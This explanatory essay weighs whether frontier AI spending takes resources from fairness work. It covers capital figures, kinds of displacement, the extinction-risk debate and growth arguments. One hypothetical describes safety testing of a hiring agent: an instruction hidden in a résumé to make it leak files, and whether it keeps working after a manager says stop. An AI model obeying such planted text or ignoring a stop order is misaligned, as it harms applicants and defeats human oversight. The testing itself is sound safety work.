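# Does investment in frontier AI displace work on fairness and social harms? The present evidence and the historical record

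## What displacement means, and how much is spent on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Building and running them takes enormous amounts of money, specialised chips and scarce, highly paid staff. Many kinds of AI system, most of them far simpler, help decide who gets a job interview or a loan, and some treat one group of people worse than another. Critics of the AI industry argue that the race to build frontier systems draws resources and attention away from such harms. Others reply that the boom pays for more work on discrimination than anyone would otherwise do, or that frontier investment and work on discrimination are largely unrelated. The history of earlier technologies also raises the question of whether harms neglected during a boom get worse or are remedied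 later.

The "displacement" that critics allege can mean at least three different things, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

### Fairness work, AI safety and frontier AI

A hypothetical employer receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and uses software to choose whom to interview. The vendor trained the software on records of past hires, and it favours people with unbroken employment. The software makes no reference to sex, but it passes 300 men and only 180 women because more of the women took time out to raise children.

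A lower pass rate might have an innocent explanation, so suppose recruiters then read all 2,000 applications and find 400 qualified people in each group. The filter had passed 280 of the qualified men and 160 of the qualified women, so it had rejected 30% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women.

That recount is an audit, a test that compares a system's results or errors across groups of people. The gap it exposed might also be illegal. Under the legal concept of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it to. Fairness work means auditing the system, repairing the filter, campaigning to get employers to check for such gaps, and suing them if they won't. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute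 for human-centered AI, gives the example of a bank that compares approval and error rates across demographic groups and fixes its credit-scoring model before using it.

AI safety work, by contrast, aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious accidents, enabling misuse or escaping human control. Suppose the employer replaces its filter with an AI agent, built on a frontier model, that reads applications and emails candidates from the company's account. A safety researcher would test whether an applicant could hide an instruction in a résumé that makes the agent leak other people's files, and whether the agent would carry on after a manager told it to stop. An agent that passed both tests could still turn away qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men.

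Frontier AI investment, finally, is the money, computing power and skilled staff that made the underlying model capable of the job at all.

Companies often group fairness and safety with privacy, transparency and security under the heading "responsible AI", which makes it hard to tell from their budgets how much they spend on each. The grouping can also hide conflicts between these goals. Stanford HAI describes recent experiments in which training that improved one of these qualities consistently made others worse. Improving privacy, for instance, reduced fairness. A company could therefore raise its responsible AI budget while its models became less fair.

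### The size of the boom

The clearest gauge of frontier AI investment is capital expenditure, the money that companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the figures that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors in late October. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, also put the year's total above $720 billion, nearly three times that of two years before. The total depends on which companies are included, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported as much as $828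 billion for five companies.

Not all of this spending is on frontier AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and even cloud data centres do plenty of ordinary computing. The totals also leave out researchers' salaries, which aren't capital expenditure, and all spending by companies outside the group. They are rough, but any correction seems unlikely to change the order of magnitude.

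The leading laboratories have raised money on a similar scale. Anthropic (2026) received about $91.6 billion from its stock market debut in November and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, before fees. It had already raised $65 billion in May. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in February, with more investors expected to join. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put OpenAI's March fundraising at $122 billion and reported a further $11 billion in November. Counting OpenAI's February and March figures as one round, the two companies raised roughly $316 billion in one year. According to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), AI received close to two thirds of all venture capital in the third quarter.

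Adding the laboratories' funding to the cloud companies' spending would count much of the same money twice. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI and signed a partnership with it on the same day. The chipmaker Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI while agreeing to supply it with computing power. When OpenAI pays a cloud company with money it has raised, the cloud company can spend that money on a data centre.

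### Why fairness work has no matching total

Nobody can give a comparable figure for spending on fairness work. Companies, universities, regulators, charities and law firms all do this work, but few record it as a separate item. Much of it is also part of other work. An engineer who adds more dialects to a speech system's training data, for example, improves both its accuracy and its fairness, so it is unclear which of the two the spending should be counted under. What counts as fair also depends on the use. Stanford HAI points out that a measure suited to a hiring tool may not suit a medical diagnosis, and concludes that standardised data for tracking fairness over time does not exist.

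The closest available figures to a budget come from a 2025 survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey. Among organisations with at least $30 billion in annual revenue, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, and 22% budgeted $50 million or more. The spending bands are broad, the top one has no upper limit, and the amounts include privacy, security and legal advice as well as fairness.

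Still, these figures give a sense of proportion. One percent of the four companies' $720 billion in capital spending is $7.2 billion. To reach that sum, 144 companies would each have to spend an entire $50 million responsible AI budget on fairness. Some companies surely spend far more than $50 million, and governments and universities also contribute, but it would be surprising if total spending on fairness came close to $7.2 billion.

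### Absolute, relative and counterfactual displacement

Suppose a company's total AI budget grows from 100 to 1,000 units, while its spending on fairness work grows from 5 to 10.

Absolute displacement means that the amount of fairness work falls as frontier AI investment rises. None occurred at this company, where fairness work doubled. Relative displacement means that fairness work becomes a smaller share of the total, even if its amount grows. The company's share fell by four fifths, from 5% to 1%, so relative displacement was large. Two people could therefore describe the change at this company in opposite ways and both be correct.

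Counterfactual displacement means there is less fairness work than there would have been without the frontier AI investment. The company's accounts don't show whether this happened, because they don't include that hypothetical amount. If fairness work would have grown to 15 without the boom, rather than the actual 10, the boom displaced 5. If it would have reached only 6, the boom added 4.

Let *F*₀ and *F*₁ be the amount of fairness work before and after the boom, *B*₀ and *B*₁ the total budgets, and *F*\* the amount of fairness work there would have been without the boom. Displacement is absolute if *F*₁ < *F*₀, relative if *F*₁/*B*₁ < *F*₀/*B*₀, and counterfactual if *F*₁ < *F*\*. Neither absolute nor relative displacement implies counterfactual displacement. For example, suppose a company's fairness work fell from 5 units to 3 because the political climate changed, but would have fallen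 to 2 without the boom because the company would have had no AI business to protect. Displacement is then absolute, even though the boom added 1 unit of fairness work.

Relative displacement is the easiest of the three to show and probably the least informative. Capital spending grew 84% in a year, so fairness work would have had to nearly double to keep pace, and there's no obvious reason why it should. A data centre costs billions because of the equipment inside it, while the main expense of an audit is people's time. Auditing the invented employer's filter takes about as much time whether the underlying model cost a million dollars or a billion.

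The amount of fairness work per decision that AI makes about people is a better measure than budget share. If the number of employers using AI to filter job applicants grew tenfold while the number of audits only doubled, applicants would be less protected than before, whatever happened to budget shares. That shortfall would be a reason to want more fairness work, but it wouldn't by itself be evidence that frontier AI had displaced any.

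The counterfactual sense is the one that matters for blame and policy. If the boom displaced 5 units of fairness work, slowing it might bring some of them back, but if it added 4, we could lose those 4 by slowing it. Since nobody observes *F*\*, the evidence has to be indirect, such as a documented decision to move people from one team to another or a comparison between companies that joined the race and similar ones that didn't.

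### Five channels

Investment in frontier AI can change the amount of fairness work only through something both fields use. There are five plausible candidates, and each could increase or reduce fairness work.

Venture capital that goes to an AI laboratory would mostly have gone to some other start-up, not to an audit of hiring software, so the totals above don't measure money lost to fairness work. Frontier AI and fairness work more likely compete for money within a company's own budget. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of the four big spenders (what remains after running costs and capital spending) fell 70% in a year, to about $62 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Managers short of cash look for savings, and a team that brings in no revenue is an obvious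 place to find them. Several companies have closed such teams, though the reasons are in dispute.

But growth can also increase spending on fairness. Most organisations with under $1 billion in revenue said in the AI Index survey that they would spend less than $5 million on responsible AI, far less than the largest companies. If a company that grows through AI comes to spend like other large companies, its fairness budget should rise, though it may well shrink as a share of revenue.

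Investment in frontier AI can also displace fairness work by drawing away its staff. Someone who can find out why a model rejects certain applicants can often help train the next model too, and that job may pay much better. Losing staff could matter more than losing funding: 59% of the surveyed organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, while 48% named budgets. These figures don't show whether frontier AI caused either problem. A boom also draws students into the field, and some of them will choose to work on discrimination. But a university needs years to train a replacement for an auditor whom a laboratory can hire away in a month.

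Computing chips are scarce. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply, Chittum reported. A university group that wants to run a large model thousands of times has to compete with paying customers for computing power. Most audits of a hiring filter need very little computing, so the shortage should mainly affect people who study frontier models themselves. The AI boom may help everyone else, because a cheap and capable model can write thousands of test résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

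Stories about frontier AI may compete with stories about fairness for public attention. Newspapers have limited space and readers have limited patience, so a story about superhuman machines may push out one about rejected job applicants. But it may also make readers more worried about AI, and editors more willing to run the story about job applicants. Figures reported by Stanford HAI are consistent with the second possibility. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. This is weak evidence, because the count mixes discrimination with deepfake scams and many other harms, and because wider use of AI creates more harm to report even if attention stays the same.

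**Political priority.** Legislators and regulators can take on only so many AI problems at once. A government that sees frontier AI as a contest with other countries may also regard rules against discrimination as a handicap. But the importance governments attach to frontier AI can also help pass laws that would otherwise fail, and a broad AI law can include protections for job applicants as well as rules for the largest models. In the AI Index survey, 43% of organisations said the European Union's AI Act had influenced their decisions on responsible AI.

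### Building AI and warning about it

Arguments about displacement often conflate investment in AI capability with talk of existential risk. Capability investment pays for chips, data centres and researchers. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The claim "Big Tech's AI obsession is starving work on bias" might refer to either the investment or the talk. Capability investment could compete with fairness work through all five channels. Talk of existential risk costs very little, and would compete mainly for public attention and political priority.

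A company can spend heavily on AI without mentioning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to its investors. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions it when presenting quarterly results. Amazon and Google didn't mention it in October, when they confirmed plans to spend at least $415 billion between them this year. Companies choose their words for investors, so this doesn't tell us what their leaders believe, but it does suggest that a company can justify spending on this scale with customer demand alone.

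Warnings about catastrophic AI risk are connected to investment in frontier AI. Anthropic issues such warnings while raising tens of billions of dollars to build frontier models. A warning that a technology could overpower humanity also implies that the technology will be very powerful, which may attract some investors. But many of the people who talk most about extinction want governments to slow or stop frontier development. If governments did so, the warnings would have reduced investment in frontier AI, regardless of how they affected the public's interest in hiring filters.

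## Whether frontier AI takes resources from fairness work: the case for and against

Critics blame both the investment in frontier AI and the talk of extinction for displacing fairness work. They say the commercial race pulls money and staff towards making models more capable, and makes an audit look like a delay. They also say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, and that AI companies benefit from this shift.

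### The race

The fullest version of the race argument is in *AI arms race 2.0*, from AI Now, an American research institute that studies the power of the technology industry. It reports that since the mid-2010s mainly industry-minded people have invoked an AI arms race between the United States and China, often when new rules were being considered. They used it to argue against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad bill on AI accountability. A data protection law would presumably have covered an ordinary hiring filter as well as ChatGPT, so an argument about beating China to frontier AI can also leave people less protected against much simpler software.

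The AI race can also change what public money is for. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* gives the example of the National AI Research Resource, an American public investment programme that began as a counterweight to the concentration of resources in industry. The programme continued, but in a 2024 memorandum the Biden administration recast it as a project for national competitiveness.

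Inside a company, the AI race probably affects fairness work more through time pressure than through budgets. Suppose an audit of a new product costs $50,000 and takes six weeks, and the product will earn $10 million a week. Waiting for the audit would cost the company $60 million in earnings, and more if a rival launched first. The threat of a lawsuit may not change this calculation much, since a settlement can be smaller than two days of those earnings. Forbes Italia's *IA, tutti temono la fine dell’umanità* (2026) recalls that SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, settled for $2.3 million after more than 400 plaintiffs alleged that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people with housing vouchers.

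A company can avoid the delay by auditing the product while building it, so the race doesn't rule out fairness work. Delay also costs money in any competitive market, including tenant screening. Anyone who blames frontier AI has to show that it raised the cost of delay.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks commercial control has damaged research as well. In *Timnit Gebru* (2026), she told Satyanarayana that her field was “corporate-driven and sloppy” and researchers neglected basic practices such as documenting their work and keeping test questions out of the training data. She proposes funding that doesn't come from corporations or the military. On that view, a bigger fairness budget at a frontier laboratory wouldn't fix much, because the laboratory would still decide what its researchers study.

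The AI Now Institute's complaint is also wider than a shortage of audits. It objects that the best-known accounts of AI risk concern either "technically framed bias" or extinction, and that both are often remote from people's material lives. It wants campaigns about wages, prices, data centres and public services. If companies hired a thousand engineers to equalise error rates, fairness work would grow, but AI Now might reasonably say that this did not address its complaint.

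### Talk of extinction

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction were widespread in September 2026. Forbes Italia reported that public fear of an AI doomsday had reached a record high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had estimated a more than 10% chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had joined Pacing the Frontier, an initiative whose goal is for developers' understanding of AI to keep up with AI that improves itself.

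Gebru objected publicly. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026) summarises her concern as one about accountability as well as attention, because humans remain responsible for what AI does and stories about extinction can obscure that. In an interview on 1 October, introduced in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of “marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent” instead of discussing their faults. She said they lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) reported that two days before the interview, President Trump and leading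 AI executives had signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House.

Other critics are more concerned with whose lives count. Forbes Italia reports that Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, considers the focus on existential threats inherently elitist because it diverts attention from the damage AI already does to poorer communities. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces a similar argument from Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now. She lists low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people among those whose existence AI already threatens or harms. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter until then. Because she objects to how the threats are ranked, she could make this argument even if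 extinction research took nothing from fairness work.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) suggests that extinction would win the competition for politicians' attention because it looks neutral. Hardly anyone disagrees that humanity should survive, whereas a rule on hiring software has opponents among employers and vendors. Talk of extinction might also speed up the race to build AI. An essay in Undark, a science magazine, points out that policymakers who believe AI is that powerful may conclude that they can't let China build it first.

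Issues other than bias might also lose attention. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes to Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of the technology industry, the view that stories of a superintelligent takeover distract the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power.

### Does extinction talk suit the companies?

The companies' record supports part of Gebru's charge. According to the AI Now Institute, Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes and developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. A later California bill, SB 813, would have let AI firms certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to protect themselves from civil lawsuits.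 This might have made it harder for a tenant or job applicant to sue.

But the same history includes SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review their most advanced models. Much of the industry fought the bill, Anthropic first opposed it and then gave it hedged support, and the governor vetoed it. Because the bill was based on warnings of catastrophe, the industry's opposition is evidence against the claim that such warnings simply serve its interests. The episode still fits a narrower version of Gebru's claim, that extinction talk suits companies as long as it leads to voluntary standards rather than binding law.

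A company can also benefit from dismissing the risk of extinction from AI. A Google vice president co-wrote one of the best-known essays against treating that risk as a global priority. The essay also argues against regulating AI research as tightly as nuclear weapons. The motives on either side are weak evidence about whether fairness work lost anything.

### The finite-attention argument

Most statements of the distraction argument assert that attention moves from one subject to the other without explaining how. Oimann, Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) note that this kind of criticism appears particularly in popular media, where there's seldom room for a mechanism. The essay with the Google co-author does supply one. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, had published a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics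 and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, replied with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions have limited capacity. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose.
2. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to gather around a few subjects.
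3. Extinction has an unfair advantage in that competition. If someone treats it as infinitely bad and multiplies that by its probability, the answer is infinite however small the probability, and extinction outranks everything else. Richards and colleagues compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God.
4. Making extinction a global priority therefore takes attention and resources from biased decision-making, lost jobs, privacy and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments.
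5. Rules written with extinction in mind may also obstruct other rules. Limits on publishing a model's code and data, for instance, could make the model less transparent and protect monopolies. A questionnaire about existential risk could take up time that a researcher would have spent checking whether a model amplifies social biases.

They conclude that research on extinction from AI may continue, but that the risk shouldn't be ranked with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which could wipe us out but which we spend little on preventing because it is improbable and we have more urgent problems.

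They concede that extinction by a rogue AI is possible, believe that most people who warn of it are sincere, and think some of the research has immediate uses, such as detecting AI systems that manipulate people. They also accept that discussing rogue AI draws the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety.

### What finite attention does and doesn't imply

Step 4 doesn't follow from scarcity alone. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 100 hours of hearings a year and spends 10 of them on AI, all on discrimination. It now wants to spend 5 hours on extinction risk.

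A committee with a fixed total of 100 hours might spend 10 of them on AI, all on discrimination, and then decide to spend 5 hours on the risk of extinction from AI. If its allowance for AI is fixed at 10 hours, discrimination drops to 5. If it takes the 5 hours evenly from all its subjects, each shrinks by 5%, and discrimination drops only to 9.5. If alarm about extinction leads the chair to double the allowance for AI, the committee can spend 5 hours on extinction and 15 on discrimination.

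Let *x* be the time newly given to extinction, *d* the fraction of it that comes out of fairness, and *e* the extra time that fairness gains because AI now seems more important. Then

change in fairness work = *e* − *dx*

and fairness loses only if *dx* is larger than *e*. In the three versions of the committee, *x* is 5. The fraction *d* is 1, then 0.1, then 0, while *e* is 0, 0 and 5. Finite attention guarantees that something gives way, but it doesn't tell us that fairness does.

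Richards and colleagues expect a focus on extinction to distract from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, as well as from present AI harms. This matters for *d* because the more causes share the loss, the less of it falls on fairness. Fairness work should lose most where somebody has set aside a fixed amount for "AI", such as at a newspaper's technology desk, in a foundation's AI programme or in a company's responsible AI team. A donor who gives to extinction research out of concern for future generations might otherwise have funded pandemic preparedness, in which case the donation takes nothing from fairness work such as auditing hiring software.

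The essay also claims that prioritising extinction risk may impair work on known harms, but not the reverse. Scarcity can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction. The asymmetry has to rest on a further claim, that work on present harms also protects against future ones. Richards and colleagues do believe this, and suggest, for example, that defences against today's AI-assisted scams would help against a superintelligence that tries to manipulate people. But they also say that some extinction research helps with present harms, so each kind of work can benefit the other. People who want to halt frontier development claim the reverse, that a halt would relieve many present harms, whereas fixing those harms one by one wouldn't prevent a catastrophe.

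Finally, displacement could be real but justified. The comparison with asteroids works only if extinction by AI is very unlikely, as Richards and colleagues judged in 2023. If the chance is more than 10% in ten years, as Hubinger estimates, the risk ranks high even without treating extinction as infinitely bad. Someone who accepts his estimate can agree that fairness work has lost resources and think the loss was worth it, but would still need to answer Whittaker on who bears that loss.

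### Why concern about AI may grow rather than move

The opposing view is that worry about one danger from AI usually increases worry about others. Someone who reads that a company can't fully control its best model learns that companies release systems they don't understand, which is also a reason to distrust a hiring filter. Policies may also overlap, since a measure against one danger often helps, or at least doesn't hinder, people working on another.

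The exceptions are mostly in politics. When campaigners present several worries about AI, an opponent can attack the one that sounds silliest and ignore the rest. Some legislators will find extinction the silliest and others will find bias the silliest, so either cause can discredit the other.

The events of 2023 can be read as support for either view. The AI Now Institute argues that existential concerns often overshadowed material harms in that year's policy debates. Its example is the British government's AI Safety Summit, where existential risk dominated the agenda. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave a speech on the sidelines about threats that were already causing harm, including faulty and discriminatory AI. AI Now interprets the speech as a protest against the summit's priorities, and it partly was, but the summit also gave Harris an occasion to talk about discrimination.

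President Biden signed an executive order on AI in the same week. AI Now, a critic of the extinction narrative, calls the order a bright spot because it gave people ways to hold the government accountable for how it bought and used AI. Nobody knows whether Biden would have signed something as strong without the alarm over frontier models, but the order suggests that talk of extinction had not crowded out all other concerns.

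### Shared tools and separate budgets

The most concrete support for the complementarity argument is that fairness and safety researchers use some of the same tools. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. AI ethics is broader than fairness work, but discrimination is one of its main subjects. Both fields develop audits, study how to explain a model's decisions, object to secrecy over training data and want better governance. Both also red-team models, which means deliberately attacking them to look for harmful behaviour.

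They then measured how far the fields deal with each other. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand. Their initial agreement with the model was only moderate on the first scale and weaker on the second, and it became substantial after they looked at the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern, which is lopsided:

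| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't engage with it | 95.4% of the total |
| Sets its concerns alongside its own without debating them | 72 |
| Engages with it and looks for common problems | 59 |
| Rejects its framing | 32 |

Only 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the safety field's framing, but that was more than four times the share of safety papers that rejected the ethics field's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2022 paper in which Deborah Raji and colleagues objected that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works, when the systems in use often don't. That objection is less convincing now for frontier models, but it may still hold for cheap screening software.

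The dispute seems much more prominent in public debate than in the research literature, where most researchers write only about their own subject. This is consistent with the fields being largely unrelated, but it doesn't rule out displacement, because a sample of published papers excludes those that were never written for lack of funding.

Fairness and safety researchers can use the same tools and still compete for resources when one group's use leaves less for the other. If a law makes a developer publish how it trained and tested a model, both groups can read the document. But a day that testers spend on one question is not available for another. Suppose a laboratory buys 100 days of outside testing for the recruitment agent described earlier. The testers could spend all 100 days on whether it leaks applicants' files and none on whether it unfairly rejects qualified women, and the laboratory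 could still truthfully report a large programme of audits.

The comparison contains a hint of this problem. Among papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own, 42–50% treated discrimination, exclusion or toxic content as a risk, against 35% of papers that didn't engage. But only 18–25% of the first group worked on methods for measuring or reducing unfairness, against 30% of the second. None of the individual differences was statistically significant after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh corrected for the number of comparisons, but the pattern is what we'd expect if researchers who bring the fields together mention discrimination more readily than they work on it.

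Responsible AI goals can conflict here too. According to one paper in the collection, methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets outsiders examine it for bias but also helps people who want to misuse it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding, but they deliberately leave funding, lobbying and zero-sum conflicts out of their analysis. They add that these forces may be the main cause of the most hostile confrontations. Their evidence suggests that cooperation is feasible but doesn't show who would pay for it.

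### Would more capable AI enlarge present harms?

Another reply to Gebru is that she is right about present harms, and that these harms are a reason to worry about frontier AI. The number of people a biased system harms depends on how many decisions it makes and how often it gets them wrong for one group. If better models lead employers, landlords and hospitals to hand more decisions to AI, today's harms will grow. On this view, people who want to slow frontier AI and people who want to protect job applicants are natural allies, even if they doubt each other's predictions.

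This argument is persuasive where frontier models make the decisions, but many of the best-documented harms came from ordinary software. Forbes Italia describes a commercial health-care algorithm that used past spending on patients to estimate how ill they were. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the algorithm rated them healthier than equally ill white patients and gave white patients priority for extra care. A freeze on frontier models would have left that system running. Better models might also make fewer biased decisions, so total harm could fall even as the number of decisions rises.

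The reply also concerns harms rather than resources. It is a reason for fairness advocates to care how fast frontier AI advances, but not to expect a share of the money spent on preventing extinction.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, which data cannot settle, but much of it depends on testable predictions. If companies outside the frontier AI race cut their fairness teams as deeply as those in it, general cost-cutting explains the cuts better than displacement does. If the race displaced fairness work in universities, researchers and grants should have moved from fairness to frontier subjects, rather than both fields growing as new people joined.

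If the distraction argument is right, people who read about extinction should worry less about discrimination. Researchers in Zurich have tested this with survey experiments. Public interest in present harms should also have dropped in 2023, when extinction dominated the news, and researchers can check this against search data from that year.

The timing of policy changes can help show whether talk of extinction or the AI race weakened government rules against discrimination. If talk of extinction was responsible, those rules should have weakened when alarm was highest. If the race was responsible, they should have weakened when governments turned to competitiveness, along with rules on catastrophic risk. The veto of California's SB 1047 points towards the race, but it is only one state bill.

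The remaining dispute is whether more capable models discriminate less in each decision, and whether any improvement is enough to offset the growing number of decisions they make.

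## What becomes of neglected harms: growth or political pressure

If frontier AI does take resources from fairness work, the damage depends on how long the neglected harms last. A woman wrongly rejected by a hiring filter may lose little if the AI boom soon creates more good jobs than there are people to fill them. She loses much more if employers still use the same filter in twenty years. Some technologists expect growth to make up for most such harms. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think that a technology's gains reach ordinary people only when those people have the power to claim them. Some harms may also become too expensive to repair by the time anyone tries.

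### Growth as the remedy

The most detailed account of what growth could do is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asks what the next five to ten years could bring if everything went right. He thinks discoveries as important as the gene-editing method CRISPR could come ten times as fast, because they depend on a tiny number of gifted researchers and AI would multiply that talent. He also thinks perhaps half of the resulting health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within the same period.

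For poverty he offers a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 would become roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's income, and population growth would delay reaching it. Still, people there would be about six times as rich within a decade, a gain that fairness work could not produce.

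This is why people who hold the growth view say that delay also harms people. If an AI-designed treatment would save 600,000 lives a year, each month of delay would mean 50,000 more deaths, and it's hard to imagine a hiring filter that does as much harm. But the comparison matters only if fairness work delays the treatment, and auditing a hiring filter doesn't do that unless the audit and the treatment need the same people, chips or officials.

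The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote more bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that “everything good is downstream of growth”. The headline of VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto, names enemies including ESG, trust and safety* lists two of his targets: social and environmental standards for investors, and the company teams that police abuse. He doesn't present his view as indifference to disadvantaged people, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 conversation that his firm reposted in January 2026, covers how technology can support marginalised communities.

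Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has said, “Could we have a bad twenty years? Absolutely,” but added that people who work towards progress will still have a better future. Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) quote the remark in *Power and Progress* as typical of the view they oppose. Twenty years is nearly half a working life, so the people who live through the bad years may not benefit from the progress that follows.

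Amodei is less confident than Andreessen. He is more confident that AI can cure diseases than that it can reduce inequality, and he would regard it as a “terrible moral failure” if poor countries were left out. Within rich countries, he expects markets to make new treatments cheaper, as they did with mobile phones, and he expects citizens to demand access and governments to respond. His optimism therefore rests partly on political pressure, the mechanism that Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise. By January 2026 he had published an essay about AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings.

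*Machines of Loving Grace* also suggests that AI could reduce bias. Judges have to interpret vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", and Amodei thinks they often do so with favouritism. AI could apply such phrases the same way each time, and researchers could look inside a model for hidden bias, which nobody can do with a judge. He wants AI to assist judges rather than replace them, accepts that AI can itself discriminate, and admits that these ideas are vague and perhaps utopian. Repeatable judgment isn't necessarily fair, since a filter that penalises career breaks will do so every time. But an auditor can find the fault by experiment, and one correction covers every later decision.

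None of this is a reason to do less fairness work. Amodei says he talks more about risks than benefits because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. The same reasoning applies to bias. If the cures will come whether or not anyone audits hiring software, an extra hour of work does more good on problems the market isn't already solving.

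The growth view's biggest problem is that growth can relieve a shortage, for example by making medicine cheap, but doesn't necessarily end discrimination. A hiring filter that rejects qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men can go on doing so after everyone's income has doubled, and the better the jobs become, the more those women lose. A defender of growth can answer that in a booming economy rejected applicants have other offers, and employers lose a lot by turning good people away. This is plausible when workers are scarce, but AI that does much of the work itself could just as easily leave employers with more applicants than they need.

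### Why gains don't spread by themselves

Acemoglu and Johnson, who shared a Nobel prize in 2024, made the opposing case in a 2022 lecture and a 2023 book, both called *Power and Progress*. They dispute what they call the productivity bandwagon, which Johnson describes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* as the notion that better technology brings higher wages, more opportunity and better health. They think this sometimes happens but is not guaranteed. Markus Academy (2023), a series of online talks at Princeton, summarised Acemoglu's two conditions: technology has to make workers more productive, and institutions have to give workers a chance to benefit.

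Technology can fail the first condition even when output per worker rises sharply. An insurance office might have ten clerks who each process 100 claims a month. If it buys software that handles 900 of the 1,000 claims and keeps two clerks for the rest, output rises to 500 claims per clerk, five times what it was, but a third clerk would have almost nothing to do. Employers hire according to what one more worker would add (marginal productivity), not output per worker (average productivity), so the office's demand for clerks falls sharply.

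The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Total pay equals output multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers:

total pay = output × labour's share

Automation raises output by cutting costs, and it lowers labour's share of it by moving tasks from people to machines. If output grows from 100 to 120 while labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, total pay falls from 60 to 54. If the share had fallen only to 55%, total pay would have risen to 66. Workers as a group therefore gain from automation only if it saves enough money, or if new kinds of work replace the old.

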